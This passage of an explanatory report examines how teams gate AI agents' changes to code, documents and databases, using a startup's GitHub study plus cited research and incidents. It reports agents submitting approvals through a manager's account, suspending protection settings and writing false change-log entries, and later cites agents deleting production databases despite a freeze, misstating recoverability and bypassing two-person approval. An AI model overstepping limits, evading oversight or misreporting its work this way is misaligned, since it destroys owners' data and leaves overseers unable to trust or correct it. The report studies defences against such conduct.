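Two answers can't establish much about reviewing in general, and both came from people whose manager had asked the questions. The study covers one startup, one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. No auditor has examined the evidence. The company's GitHub plan didn't include access to the organization's audit log, so the history of the protection settings comes from the transcripts and from a change log that agents helped write and that includes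 the four false entries.

The merge results are more reliable because they come from GitHub's own records of reviews and test runs. The 27% share depends on how one technical lead organized the work, so it doesn't show how common such approvals are elsewhere. But on other teams too, an account record probably can't distinguish a person's approval from an agent's if both use the same login.

### Giving agents their own accounts

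An *agent identity* is an account that belongs only to an agent, so its actions are not recorded as a person's. GitHub lets organizations create these accounts for automation. If Manji's reviewing session had used one, the 71 approvals would have appeared under an agent's name. Manji mentions another project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after discovering the same problem.

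Giving an agent its own account makes the record of who did what more accurate, but it may not stop a change from being merged without a second person's approval. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. An agent with write access could still approve an engineer's change, and that approval would satisfy an ordinary one-approval rule.

Giving agents their own accounts can also weaken separation of duties. At Bashi AI, 185 of the 263 merges came from pull requests that Manji's sessions had opened through the lead account. GitHub treated Manji as the author of those pull requests, so somebody else had to approve them. If the sessions had used their own account, GitHub would not have treated Manji as the author, and Manji could have both ordered a change and given the only approval it required.

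GitHub closes this gap for its own coding agent, Copilot, by not counting the approval of the person who requested the change. This treats the requester as the change's maker, which seems right for separation of duties. A programmer who requests a fix wants it to work and may still have any misunderstanding that went into the request.

The rule applies to pull requests that Copilot creates, and doesn't help when another company's agent works through a programmer's own account. It also wouldn't have prevented the 71 approvals. Those changes came from the engineers' accounts and the approvals from the lead's, so even if GitHub had recorded who requested each change, the requester and approver would probably have appeared to be different people. The rule restricts the requester, but doesn't require a person rather than an agent to give the second approval. A programmer working alone also can't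 satisfy it.

### Counting only people's approvals

Manji mainly proposes combining agent identities with a code-owner file that lists only people, and requiring a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still comment on changes and submit reviews, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. With both measures in place, a person's account would have had to approve the 71 changes.

The list has to cover every file, because an agent with write access could still approve changes to a path without an owner. The team would also need to keep the credentials for approving accounts where agents can't use them, for example by having people approve from a device on which no agent runs. If an agent can use the lead's login, its approval looks like a person's and satisfies the people-only rule.

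Even then, the rule only establishes that a person submitted the approval. That person may have read the code, checked an agent's findings, or approved the change without reviewing either. Manji suggests that teams state what an approval means and occasionally ask reviewers what they read.

GitHub can require approval from someone other than the last person to push. This would stop an agent from adding a commit through the lead account and then giving the only approval through the same account. Bashi AI's merge script often made the last push when it updated a branch from main. For some of the 71 merges, the lead account had both made that update and given the approval. The option might have blocked those merges, but only if GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs review, which Manji hasn't tested. It wouldn't stop one agent from pushing through an engineer's account and another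 from approving through the lead's.

### Keeping the settings out of agents' reach

Allowing only people to change the protection settings would have prevented the suspensions in September and October, or at least required a person to make them. This restriction again requires separate accounts, because an agent using an administrator's login has the administrator's rights. It would not have affected the 71 approvals, which went through while the protection was working normally.

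A small company will also find it hard to separate the people who control the rules from those who work under them. On a team of three, the administrator probably writes or directs code too, and could still suspend a rule under pressure, as people did before agents. Manji recommends logging every change to the settings, including who or what made it and why. The log should come from a system that agents can't edit, or it may repeat the mistake in Bashi AI's change log.

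Three days after the study period, Bashi AI had adopted few of these measures. Agents still acted through the lead account, the branches used for stacks were still unprotected, and the rule about the last push was off. Manji planned to introduce agent identities and approval by human code owners before the auditor tested the company's controls. By October 16, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, so Manji expects them to be among the changes the auditor can examine.

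Manji also intends to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description, the part of a SOC 2 report where a company explains its systems and controls. AICPA is revising the criteria for that description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It has separately proposed new criteria for the controls themselves. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance and the risks of automated decisions, among other subjects (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). AICPA is taking comments on the draft until January 15, 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier.

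## What an approval record must show

GitHub's records don't show whether a person decided to give any of the 71 approvals that agents submitted at Bashi AI. *Approval provenance* is evidence of who decided to approve a change, who or what submitted the approval, which revision it covers, and when and on what basis it was given.

### Nine fields

For the shop's discount fix, a complete approval record would have nine fields. The entries below are invented.

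| Field | Entry for the discount fix | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content | Commit 7c1e, for merging into main | The approval carries over to later edits that nobody reviewed |
| Preparer | A coding agent, at a programmer's request | The programmer who ordered the change may also give its only approval |
| Submitter | The payments engineer, on GitHub's website | An agent's click looks like a person's |
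| Decider | The payments engineer | Nobody knows whom to ask about the decision, or whether a person made one |
| Authority | Payment owner, under version 6 of the approval policy | Someone with write access accepts a risk that isn't theirs to accept |
| What the decider examined | The changed lines, the test results and ten recalculated orders | A glance and a thorough check look the same |
| Meaning | The discount amounts are correct | Two reviewers each assume that the other checked the amounts |
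| Time | 10:20, one minute before the merge | An approval given afterwards passes for one given in advance |
| Conditions | None | The gate counts "yes, if you also fix the refund page" as a plain yes |

One party can properly decide on an approval and another submit it. For example, the payments engineer might read the fix on a phone and tell an agent to submit the approval. But a record that names only the engineer would look the same if the agent had approved the fix on its own.

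An approval record must identify the version of the authority rules in force at the time, because those rules change. If the payments engineer joins another team in May, someone checking a March approval has to know which rules applied in March.

Of the nine fields, the platform can fill in the content, the submitting account and the time. The team can define authority and meaning once, in a policy that each approval refers to. The approver then only has to write a line or two about what they checked and any conditions.

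### What GitHub can supply

Manji drew up five questions that an auditor might ask about a change, and compared them with GitHub's records. The table condenses the result.

| Auditor's question | What GitHub supplies | What GitHub can't show | What the team should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The reviewing account, the review's state and its time | Whether a person or an agent decided, and whether an agent submitted the approval | Separate agent identities, and the session and decision behind each approval |
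| Was the approved version the one merged? | The approved commit and the head revision | How well an approval covers a combined change built from a stack | The target branch of every merge, and an approval of the final combined revision |
| Did the required tests pass first? | The check's commit, start, end and result | What the check contained at the time | A history of the check's jobs, and the exact run a merge tool relied on |
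| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every change to the settings, with its time and reason, and results for each branch |
| Who merged it? | The merging account and the time | Whether a person, a script or an agent merged it, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and the instruction it followed |

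Until October 7, Bashi AI's required check "test" was a single job. The team then split it into parallel jobs for code analysis, tests and database changes, but kept the name. A passing "test" check from October 5 therefore doesn't prove the same thing as one from October 9, although GitHub shows them identically.

GitHub reliably supplies two of the nine fields, the content and the time. It supplies only accounts for the preparer and the submitter. Reviewers can write the other five fields into a comment, but the gate does not check comments.

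Even the content field can become less useful if somebody rewrites the branch. In 51 of the 106 cases where GitHub dismissed an approval at Bashi AI, a rewrite had removed the approved commit from the pull request's history. A team that wants to show later what a reviewer approved has to keep the approved commits.

Manji describes a typical pull request from the enforced period, which began on October 3. It came from an engineer's account, changed 922 lines, and had agent markers on its four commits. The merge script updated the branch, an engineer's account approved the final revision, the required check passed, and the lead account merged the change less than a minute later. This record meets the gate's requirements, but it doesn't show who decided to approve or merge the change. For changes approved through the lead account, the session transcripts didn't show who made those decisions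 either.

### The account that merged and the person who decided

Public projects have the same gap. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools, mostly between April and September 2025. They sorted the pull requests into six categories, by whether a human or an agent initiated each one and whether a human, an agent or nobody merged it. They counted the account behind the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the change as the approver. They treated an account as an agent's if GitHub listed it as a bot or its login name contained a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude", and as a human's otherwise.

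Agent accounts started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while human accounts started more than 95% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Human accounts did almost all of the merging. Accounts classified as agents made only 54 merges (0.24%), and these accounts were often general automation bots rather than the coding agents themselves.

Chung and Hassan traced all 54 bot-merged changes. In 33 cases, a person had completed a review before the merge, so the bot probably only carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Somebody may have set GitHub to merge automatically after the tests, or waived the rules once, or an agent may have made the decision. The event log looks the same in each case. The protection settings might have helped distinguish these possibilities, but only people with administrative access to the repository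 can see them.

The study treats the 21 merges, 0.07% of the whole sample, as an upper limit on how often agents decided alone. That limit holds only if agents never use people's accounts. The same method would count every merge through Bashi AI's lead account as human, although agent sessions issued the command for most of them. The finding about OpenAI's tools has the same weakness, since it may partly reflect whose accounts the tools use for their commits. The study is good evidence about which accounts merge agents' work, but it can't show how often a person made the decision.

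### What an approver vouches for

GitHub uses one word, "approved", for every approval. US rules for electronic records at companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, such as drug makers, require more detail. These rules are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must also appear in any display or printout that people read.

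Those four meanings would suit the order-status change. The programmer who directed the agent could sign for authorship, a colleague for review, and the Order and Payment owners for responsibility. On GitHub, the colleague's approval would look the same as the owners' approvals.

A signature's one-word meaning can still be too vague. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, printed a question from a company whose documents often had up to ten reviewers. The company listed their names and titles, but an auditor objected that it hadn't defined what each person was responsible for reviewing. The magazine replied that the regulations don't give much detail about this. The section of Part 11 on what a signature must show doesn't require signers to list what they examined.

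Approval is also only one of a reviewer's possible answers. CHAP, the draft standard for shared workspaces by Shahid and colleagues, has separate events for requesting a review, approving, rejecting, overriding, abstaining and escalating. An abstention records that the reviewer or agent should not decide the matter, for example because the evidence is insufficient. In the shop, a separate abstention event would distinguish a Payment owner who declines to decide from one who rejects the change or hasn't opened it.

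In an override, a person approves an edited version of an agent's draft. CHAP keeps a hash (a kind of fingerprint, explained below) of the original, the exact edits, the result, the reviewer, the reason, the policies involved and the time. In one example, a reviewer softens a message because its tone was "too procedural" for a customer of eight years. An optional flag records whether the reviewer only reworded the agent's decision or replaced it. An agent whose decisions are often reworded may just write badly, but one whose decisions are often replaced is making the wrong ones.

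CHAP has no event for a conditional approval. A reviewer who wants one more fix has to reject the draft or make the fix in an override. This restriction seems sensible because the condition can't get lost between the approval and the merge.

Shahid and colleagues have tested whether software can follow the protocol, but not whether using it improves decisions. The project's two reference implementations, one in TypeScript and one in Python, support all 39 methods and pass the same conformance tests. The project does not yet have an implementation by an independent team, fuller tests of how the software handles invalid messages, a way to keep sensitive entries confidential, pilot projects, or comparative studies. The workplace stories that accompany the protocol are illustrations.

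### Tying an approval to exact content

A *content hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file or set of files. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can practically construct different content with the same hash. Git's commit identifiers are hashes, so a GitHub approval that names a commit identifies its exact content.

A *digital signature* connects that content to a key. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider can then verify the approval without trusting GitHub's database, but still has to know whose key it is and who can use it.

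An *attestation* is a signed statement about a piece of content. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a widely used format with three main parts: the hash of the content, the type of claim, and the claim itself. in-toto also maintains ready-made claim types for common uses. A team could define its own type for approvals and put the other eight fields in the claim.

The open-source tool gittuf, which adds security checks to Git, uses this format for code review approvals. Each approval records the branch, its state before the change, and the result of the merge, calculated in advance. This is stricter than recording the head revision. If the payments engineer approves the gift-card page while main is still at *M*, the approval covers the step from *M* to *M* + *B*. If the discount fix merges first, the step becomes *M* + *A* to *M* + *A* + *B*, and the approval no longer applies.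 gittuf identifies each person or bot by a unique signing key and ignores the commit's author email, which is easy to fake.

gittuf also keeps a signed log of which commit each branch pointed to. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so a later alteration breaks the chain. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains why attestations about finished software need this log as a complement. They can name the commit that the software came from, but not whether that commit was ever a legitimate latest version of its branch. If an agent built a release of the shop's app from its own unreviewed branch, an attestation naming the commit would be perfectly accurate.

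Starting at the second of its four levels, SLSA requires the code-hosting platform to issue such evidence when the branch changes. It suggests separate attestations for the code review and for how the platform verified people's identities, but lets each platform choose their format. SLSA standardizes only a summary, which identifies the revision, who verified it and which level it reached. A customer who receives the summary can see that a revision reached level 3, but not who approved it or what they examined.

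### When a draft changes after approval

A hash can also stop a changed draft from taking effect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes this for organizations that exchange trade data, where agents may draft data-sharing policies but only people may approve them. The publishing service requires an approval that is valid only for the hash of one exact draft, can be used once and expires soon. A service that no agent can contact issues the approval, and the system logs the approver's identity.

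Applied to the shop's travel policy, let *h* be the hash of the approved draft and *e* the ticket's expiry time. The publishing service accepts a draft *d* at time *t* only if

$$H(d) = h \;\land\; t < e \;\land\; \text{the ticket is unused}$$

where *H*(*d*) is the hash that the service calculates from the draft it actually receives. At 10:00, the head of finance approves the draft that lowers the spending limit from $500 to $300, and the approval service issues a ticket that expires at 10:15.

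| Time | What the agent tries to publish | Hash matches | Ticket in date | Ticket unused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The draft with an added sentence that exempts hotel bookings | No | Yes | Yes | Refused; the limit stays at $500 |
| 10:08 | The approved draft, restored exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published; the limit is $300 |
| 10:13 | The approved draft again, after finance has gone back to $500 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused; the limit stays at $500 |

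At 10:05, the agent may only have been trying to help, but the service doesn't need to determine whether the added sentence matters. The agent can restore the approved text or ask for a new approval. The ticket works only once so that the agent can't reuse a real approval from the head of finance to reverse finance's latest decision, as in the attempt at 10:13. The ticket also expires, so the agent can't find it unused a month later and use it then.

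Code platforms can already do part of this. Bashi AI's merge script checked a commit, then included that commit's identifier in the merge command to guard against a last-moment push.

Lee and Lee argue that their design prevents unauthorized publication because agents cannot reach the approval service, but they ran no experiment that attacked this part of the design. If an agent gained access to the approver's login, it could request a valid ticket for an altered draft.

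The hash also covers only the draft. If the travel policy exempts "senior staff" and a separate list defines who they are, an agent can change the policy's effect without changing its hash by editing the list. Lee and Lee treat such linked definitions as part of what people must approve. They also warn that the text a reviewer sees on screen can differ from what the software reads, in which case the ticket would be valid for content the reviewer never saw.

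### Evidence that an agent could have written

Linking log entries by hash makes later tampering visible, but it can't show that an entry was false from the start. It would not have exposed the four entries in Bashi AI's change log that wrongly recorded a passing check.

For this reason, Manji doesn't count a decision record as independent evidence if an agent can write it. If an agent adds "approved on the payments engineer's instruction" or a session number to a review, that is only the agent's claim. A record does count if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent can access.

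Signatures don't remove this problem. In CHAP's signed version, participants sign their own messages, so the service that keeps the log can't invent a reviewer's approval, but an agent that can use the reviewer's key can still forge one. CHAP's basic version doesn't require signatures, and without them the log is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it.

### Attention and judgment

Even if all the keys are safe and the payments engineer personally signed the approval, the signature doesn't show that the engineer read the change. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review are indistinguishable in the event data they used. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP doesn't defend against people who approve without reading. Lee and Lee assume that approvers are honest but have limited attention, and think a system can limit and measure fatigue but not eliminate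 it.

The field for what the decider examined helps somewhat, especially if it links to something others can check. The results of the ten recalculated orders are better evidence than a ticked box saying "amounts checked", because a colleague can repeat the calculation. They still don't prove good judgment, since the engineer may have picked ten simple orders and missed the one kind of discount that the fix gets wrong.

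Requiring more text can also make reviews worse. Shahid and colleagues worry that structured reviews could overburden people and encourage mechanical approval. A reviewer with forty approvals to write will probably paste the same sentence into each or have an agent write them. The shop would do better to require all nine fields for changes to payments and refunds, where it may later need to explain a decision, and accept an ordinary GitHub approval for a new button color.

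## Gates for documents, databases and business records

Many of the shop's riskiest changes never pass through GitHub. An agent can reword the refund policy in a document, change a customer's address in a database or send a supplier a payment. Many tools for this work save edits directly to the live version, with no separate branch for proposed changes.

Automated tests also help less. A test can catch a discount function that returns 500 instead of 5, but no program can work out from a travel policy whether the spending limit should be $300 or $500. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse. A programmer can often revert a bad merge before customers get the new version, but nobody can recall an email or a bank transfer as easily.

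### Suggested edits

The simplest gate for a document shows an agent's edits as suggestions. In Google Docs, the AI assistant Gemini suggests changes that the user can accept one at a time or all at once (Google, *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*). 9to5Google (2026) reports that the suggestions stay private until the user approves them. Gemini can also suggest edits in response to colleagues' comments, a feature Google (2026) announced in July.

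Gemini can't change the document until someone accepts the edit, but the person who accepts it is the one who asked for it. If an employee with edit access asks Gemini to lower the travel limit and clicks "accept", the new limit takes effect before the head of finance sees it. A human colleague's suggestion would have gone to the document's owner. The shop could give most employees comment-only access, but they then couldn't use Gemini's comment features, which require edit access.

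Microsoft Word relies more on correcting changes afterwards. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that Copilot changes the document directly, and that users can undo its edits or return to an earlier version. Word marks the edits for later acceptance only if Track Changes is on. In shared documents, however, when Copilot draws on the user's organizational data, it first shows a preview in the chat, which the user has to confirm. Microsoft says this is to avoid revealing sensitive content to collaborators, and the preview doesn't check whether the user has authority over the document.

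According to the same support page, Copilot can't turn Track Changes on or off, and it can't accept tracked changes, so a person has to accept them. *Copilot in Word*, a Microsoft announcement (Hendrich, 2026), describes a preview version that can turn Track Changes on when asked. A team that needs tracked edits should probably turn it on manually. If Copilot rewrites a paragraph that has a comment attached, Word may delete the comment, so a colleague's objection to the $300 limit could disappear along with the old wording.

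Notion offers an earlier gate called Plan mode, in which its agent makes no edits until the user approves a plan that lists the steps and usually the pages it will change. Users have to turn this mode on, and their approval covers the planned changes but not the final wording. Collab365's *Notion agents can now work inside your pages and wait for approval* (2026) describes a newer option in which the agent proposes edits and the user approves or rejects each one.

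Limiting an agent to suggested edits matters most when people share the agent. Notion warns that people can use a Custom Agent with write access to edit pages they can't access themselves. If a budget agent can edit the travel policy, everyone who can give it instructions may be able to change the spending limit. Limiting the agent to suggestions would help only if the policy's owner, rather than the person instructing the agent, decides whether to accept them.

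### Publication and signatures

Some systems keep a draft and a published version of the same page. Readers see the published version while editors work on the draft. Publication is the gate, provided the agent has no permission to publish. Other agents should read only the published version when they need a binding fact, since unaccepted drafts can mislead them.

Pimcore is a platform for managing product data and web content. Its *HITL Proposals* ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop") describes how a user who approves an agent's changes can save them as a draft or publish them. Images and other files have no draft state, so if one set of changes includes a product page and an image's metadata, "Save as draft" saves the page changes as a draft but applies the metadata changes immediately.

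Publishing puts a document in force, but a company may also want someone to be responsible for its content. The Agentic Software Architecture Workflow (A-SAW), which Klatt and colleagues built and tested, uses signatures for this. Every design document that an agent drafts enters the company's repository as a merge request. A table in the document names the agent if no human expert has reviewed the draft. In production use, a practitioner signs there instead and takes over responsibility for the document.

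Two people sign the document. The architect in charge of it checks the diagrams, the reasons given for decisions and the component names. The chief architect or the system's owner checks that the design fits the rest of the company's architecture. The revision history lists every change between the first draft and approval, along with the reviewer who asked for it.

The workflow runs automated checks on documents, similar to software tests. The checks compare each component's identifier with a shared catalog and block documents whose identifiers don't match. When the agent lacks information, it has to leave a visible "TODO" marker instead of plausible filler, and the checks look for leftover markers. A language model carries out these controls from written instructions, so they are weaker than rules enforced by ordinary software. In the evaluation, 4 of the 13 agent-written documents contained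 identifiers with no catalog entry, because the workflow had no step for adding the agent's proposed new names.

The interviews show how much a signature depends on the signer's knowledge and time. The 13 practitioners each had about half an hour to generate a document, review it and improve it. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who found nothing lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review. Nine of the 13 accepted their drafts largely unchanged, and several blamed the time limit. At least five of those nine had noticed or suspected an error, although they may have corrected it first.

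One participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting such a document would take at least a day. Another felt no ownership of the result "because there was no input from my side". Under the workflow's rules, that participant's signature would still have transferred responsibility. The company therefore needs to choose signers who know the subject and let them spend some of the time the agent saved on reviewing the document.

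### Rules for sharing data

Some documents are also instructions to software. When companies exchange trade data, a published policy can determine which partner's programs may read which fields of a customs document, and a server enforces the policy automatically. A bad edit to the policy can expose data as soon as it takes effect, even if no employee reads it.

Lee and Lee propose a review path for policies that agents draft. It has four main parts, in addition to approvals that are valid only for one exact draft:

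1. The reviewer sees the draft as a set of differences from the published policy. A first publication has nothing to compare with, so it always gets the stricter review.
2. Software flags any change that might loosen the policy, for example by adding a permission, weakening a prohibition or naming a new party. If the software can't tell whether a change loosens or tightens the policy, it flags the change.
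3. Two approvers examine a flagged draft. An unflagged draft takes the ordinary path, which also ends with a person.
4. Each approver may act on only a limited number of flagged drafts per period. The rest wait, and the system publishes the length of the queue so that everyone can see when approvers are overloaded.

A separate quota for each participating company keeps one company from filling the queue with harmless drafts.

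The software must also monitor definitions outside the policy, such as the list of "senior staff" that the travel policy relies on. In Lee and Lee's example, a policy requires programs to remove the most sensitive fields, including the consignee (the party receiving the goods). An agent proposes moving "consignee" to the least sensitive class. The edit looks like a corrected label, but it would let programs read the consignee's name.

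Lee and Lee constructed 90 single edits to one agreement and calculated how each would affect 344,512 possible requests for data, but they did not test this path with people. Seventy-five of the edits changed who could obtain data or weakened a duty, such as the duty to remove sensitive fields. Six of those 75 changed only a field's class, so a filter that read only the policy text necessarily missed them. The fuller filter flagged all six because its rules cover every change of class.

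Under the broad reading of the rules, which Lee and Lee now recommend, the fuller filter flagged all 90 edits, including the 15 that had no effect. The set contained no ordinary, harmless edits, so the experiment can't show whether the filter would save reviewers work. Flagged edits counted as successes once they reached the stricter review, and nobody measured whether two human approvers would recognize the consignee edit as more than a corrected label.

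The cap was tested only in a simulation, which assumed 20 reviews per approver per period. At the lowest rate of new drafts, three approvers kept up with 200 companies, but with 500 companies the queue kept growing. A cap can prevent hurried approvals, but there must still be enough approvers to review the drafts.

### Keeping changes out of the live database

Suppose a supplier raises its prices, and an agent proposes new prices for 1,200 of the shop's products. The agent could write them to a *staging table*, a separate table that the website doesn't read. The head of purchasing compares the proposed prices with the current ones, and a program with its own credentials copies the approved prices into the live table. This is a gate only if the agent's credentials let it read the live table but not change it.

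A *database branch* is a separate copy of the database that an agent can change without affecting customers. It suits changes to the database's structure, such as splitting the order status "cancelled" in two, because the team can run all of the shop's software against the copy. But accepting a branch is harder than merging code, because the live database keeps receiving orders while the agent works. Replacing it with the branch would erase those orders, so the team normally has to run the approved change again on the live database.

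Replit, a platform where people build apps with the help of an AI agent, uses a similar procedure for structural changes. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent works on a development database, and customers use a separate production database. When the owner publishes an update, Replit flags changes that could delete data and lets the owner try the app on a copy of the production database with the changes applied. Replit changes the production database itself only after the owner approves. The owner still has to read Replit's questions carefully, because if they rename a column but don't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the column's data.

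If the program applies the new prices in one transaction, a crash can't leave 600 updated and 600 not. But if the program left the transaction open while a manager read the new prices, nobody else could edit those records. It is better to get approval first and then run a short transaction.

Databases can also enforce constraints, such as a rule that no price may be negative. These are the nearest equivalent to required checks. That rule would reject a price of –$42 for the kettle but let $4.20 through.

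### An update of 1,200 records

Say the head of purchasing approves the 1,200 new prices at 10:00, and the program applies them at 14:00. In between, employees change 37 of the records by hand. One is the record for the kettle, which is at version 7 with a price of $40 when the head of purchasing approves an increase to $42. At 11:00, a colleague cuts the price to $35 for a sale, which makes the record version 8.

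A version check refuses to write if the record has changed since approval. For the kettle, the program would send this instruction:

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 42, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 311 AND version = 7;
```

The database finds no product 311 at version 7, so it changes nothing and reports that it updated zero rows. The program checks the version and writes the price in a single instruction because a colleague's edit could arrive between two separate steps.

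The shop has to decide what the 37 mismatches mean for the rest of the update.

| Method | Records updated at 14:00 | Result for the 37 |
|---|---|---|
| No version check | 1,200 | The approved prices overwrite the newer ones |
| Check each record separately | 1,163 | They keep their newer prices and need a new decision |
| Check all records in one transaction | 0 | One mismatch cancels the update, so all 1,200 wait |

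The second method seems best for prices, since a toaster's price rarely depends on a kettle's. The 37 need a new decision because the head of purchasing approved raising a kettle's price from $40 to $42 and never considered a kettle on sale for $35. The third method suits records that must change together, such as the two sides of a transfer between accounts.

Canceling the whole update over one mismatch works badly for large batches. If each record has a 37 in 1,200 chance of changing before the update runs, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* records changes is

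$$\left(1 - \frac{37}{1200}\right)^n$$

The chance that no record changes during the four-hour wait is about 53% for 20 records and practically zero for 1,200. Applying the update sooner helps much more. At the same pace of 37 edits in four hours, if a program applied the update within a minute of approval, all 1,200 records would still be unchanged about 86% of the time.

The check covers only the price records. If the supplier withdraws its increase at noon, the versions of those records don't change, so 1,163 pointless increases still go through. To prevent that, the proposal would also have to specify the version of the supplier's price list it relies on.

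### Proposal tools and direct-write tools

An agent can change a database only through the tools it has, so the choice of tools can serve as the gate. Pimcore has separate tools for proposing a change and for writing it directly. An administrator assigns these tools to agents through permission groups, and an agent with only the proposal tools can't skip review.

When an agent uses a proposal tool, Pimcore proceeds as follows:

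1. The server checks the proposed values without writing them, stores them, and returns only an identifier to the language model.
2. The user sees the current and proposed values side by side and can approve them, reject them or ask for a revision.
3. After approval, the server checks the user's permissions again and compares the record's modification date with the one it stored. It writes the stored values only if both checks succeed.

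The model doesn't have to repeat the values after the review, so it can't drop or invent a field at that point. Pimcore gives this as a reason for the design, because models tend to lose data when they copy long structures.

The group names are easy to misread. For product records, the write tools in the group ending in "write" now only propose changes, while the tools that write directly are in the group ending in "direct-write". The first group used to include a tool that created records without approval, until Pimcore moved it. An administrator should check which tools a group contains, especially after an upgrade.

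Pimcore's review has the same weakness as Gemini's suggestions, because only the user whose chat produced a proposal can see it and decide on it. Not even an administrator can step in. GitHub, by contrast, doesn't count a requester's approval of Copilot's code. Pimcore is stricter when an agent runs unattended under a service account. It assigns the proposal to the people responsible for that account, and the account can never apply its own proposal. A company might want a second person to review every change to refund rules, including those proposed in a chat.

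An approved change can also fail partway. If Pimcore fails halfway through a change to several linked data definitions, it can't undo the part it has already made. It marks the change as partially applied, lists what is live and what is missing, and offers to have the agent propose the rest.

Pimcore recommends proposals for anything that users see, and direct writing only for narrowly limited automation. A company can use this distinction to let low-risk edits through without review. The shop's version might look like this:

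| Agent's edit | Gate |
|---|---|
| Correcting the spelling in internal product notes | Direct write, with a log |
| Changing one product's price | Proposal and one approver |
| Changing refund rules or access to customer data | Proposal and two approvers |
| Deleting a live table or its backups | No tool for it |

If the shop's website takes 20% off everything tagged "sale", an agent that adds the tag changes a price. Tags therefore may not belong in the first row, although they seem to and Pimcore has a direct-write tool for them. Lee and Lee's reclassified fields cause the same problem. Before letting a kind of edit through, the shop has to find out which programs act on the data.

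### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had been testing the agent and documenting the experiment online. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. By SaaStr's own account, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

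The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that the records were real but belonged to a demonstration app, and that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. A language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, and it is easier to establish that a gate was missing.

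At the time, Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and production, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr's team hadn't realized this. The freeze seems to have existed only as instructions to the agent, so no permission setting blocked the deletion and nobody had to approve it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The Stack quotes Masad's announcement that the company had spent the weekend starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and that staging environments would follow. Masad also promised better rollback and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation was in beta testing that month.

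Replit's agent can now read a copy of the production database but can't change production data, which the owner can still edit by hand. With this restriction in place, the agent in the 2025 incident could have deleted only test data. Replit took time to extend the restriction to every app. It shut down an older kind of shared database only in June 2026, and its documentation still includes instructions for checking whether an app uses one database for both testing and production. The restriction covers only databases that Replit manages, so an owner who connects an app to an outside database has to limit the agent's access there separately.

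Keeping staging and production databases separate doesn't protect production if an agent holds credentials for both. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 695 reported incidents, describes a coding agent doing routine work in a staging environment for a company called PocketOS. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed deletions in production. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups.

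An agent can also inherit a person's exemption from a gate. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval Amazon normally required for production changes. Kiro deleted the environment in order to recreate it, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

### Restoring data and undoing effects

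Backups helped Lemkin because the agent hadn't deleted them and the harm was mostly confined to the database. A backup that the agent's credentials can delete offers little protection, as PocketOS found. Even an intact backup restores only what it contains. Replit's *Production Databases* notes that restoring the production database to an earlier time doesn't change the app itself. The owner has to roll back the app separately and republish it, or the new code may look for a column that the restored database doesn't have.

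Restoring a whole database to an earlier time also removes everything people added after that time. Suppose the shop's program sets the kettle's price to $4.20 instead of $42 at 14:00, and somebody notices at 16:00. Going back to 13:59 would correct the price but erase two hours of orders for every product. It would be better to restore only the wrong prices from a saved list of old values, using the same version check as before so that the repair doesn't overwrite a newer correction.

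By 16:00, 90 customers have bought the kettle, and the shop has charged their cards and emailed confirmations. Restoring the table doesn't undo those charges or emails. The shop can either cancel the orders, refund the money and apologize, or deliver the kettles and give up $3,402 in revenue. These are new actions with their own consequences, and some of them may need approval too.

Wang and colleagues found that in 42 of the 695 incidents, the people affected couldn't undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy. The figure covers only reported cases, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is. About half of the 42 involved agents acting largely on their own. One such agent removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Wang and colleagues argue that an action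 can be undone only if the original operation preserved what is needed to reverse it, so designers have to plan for reversal before the agent acts.

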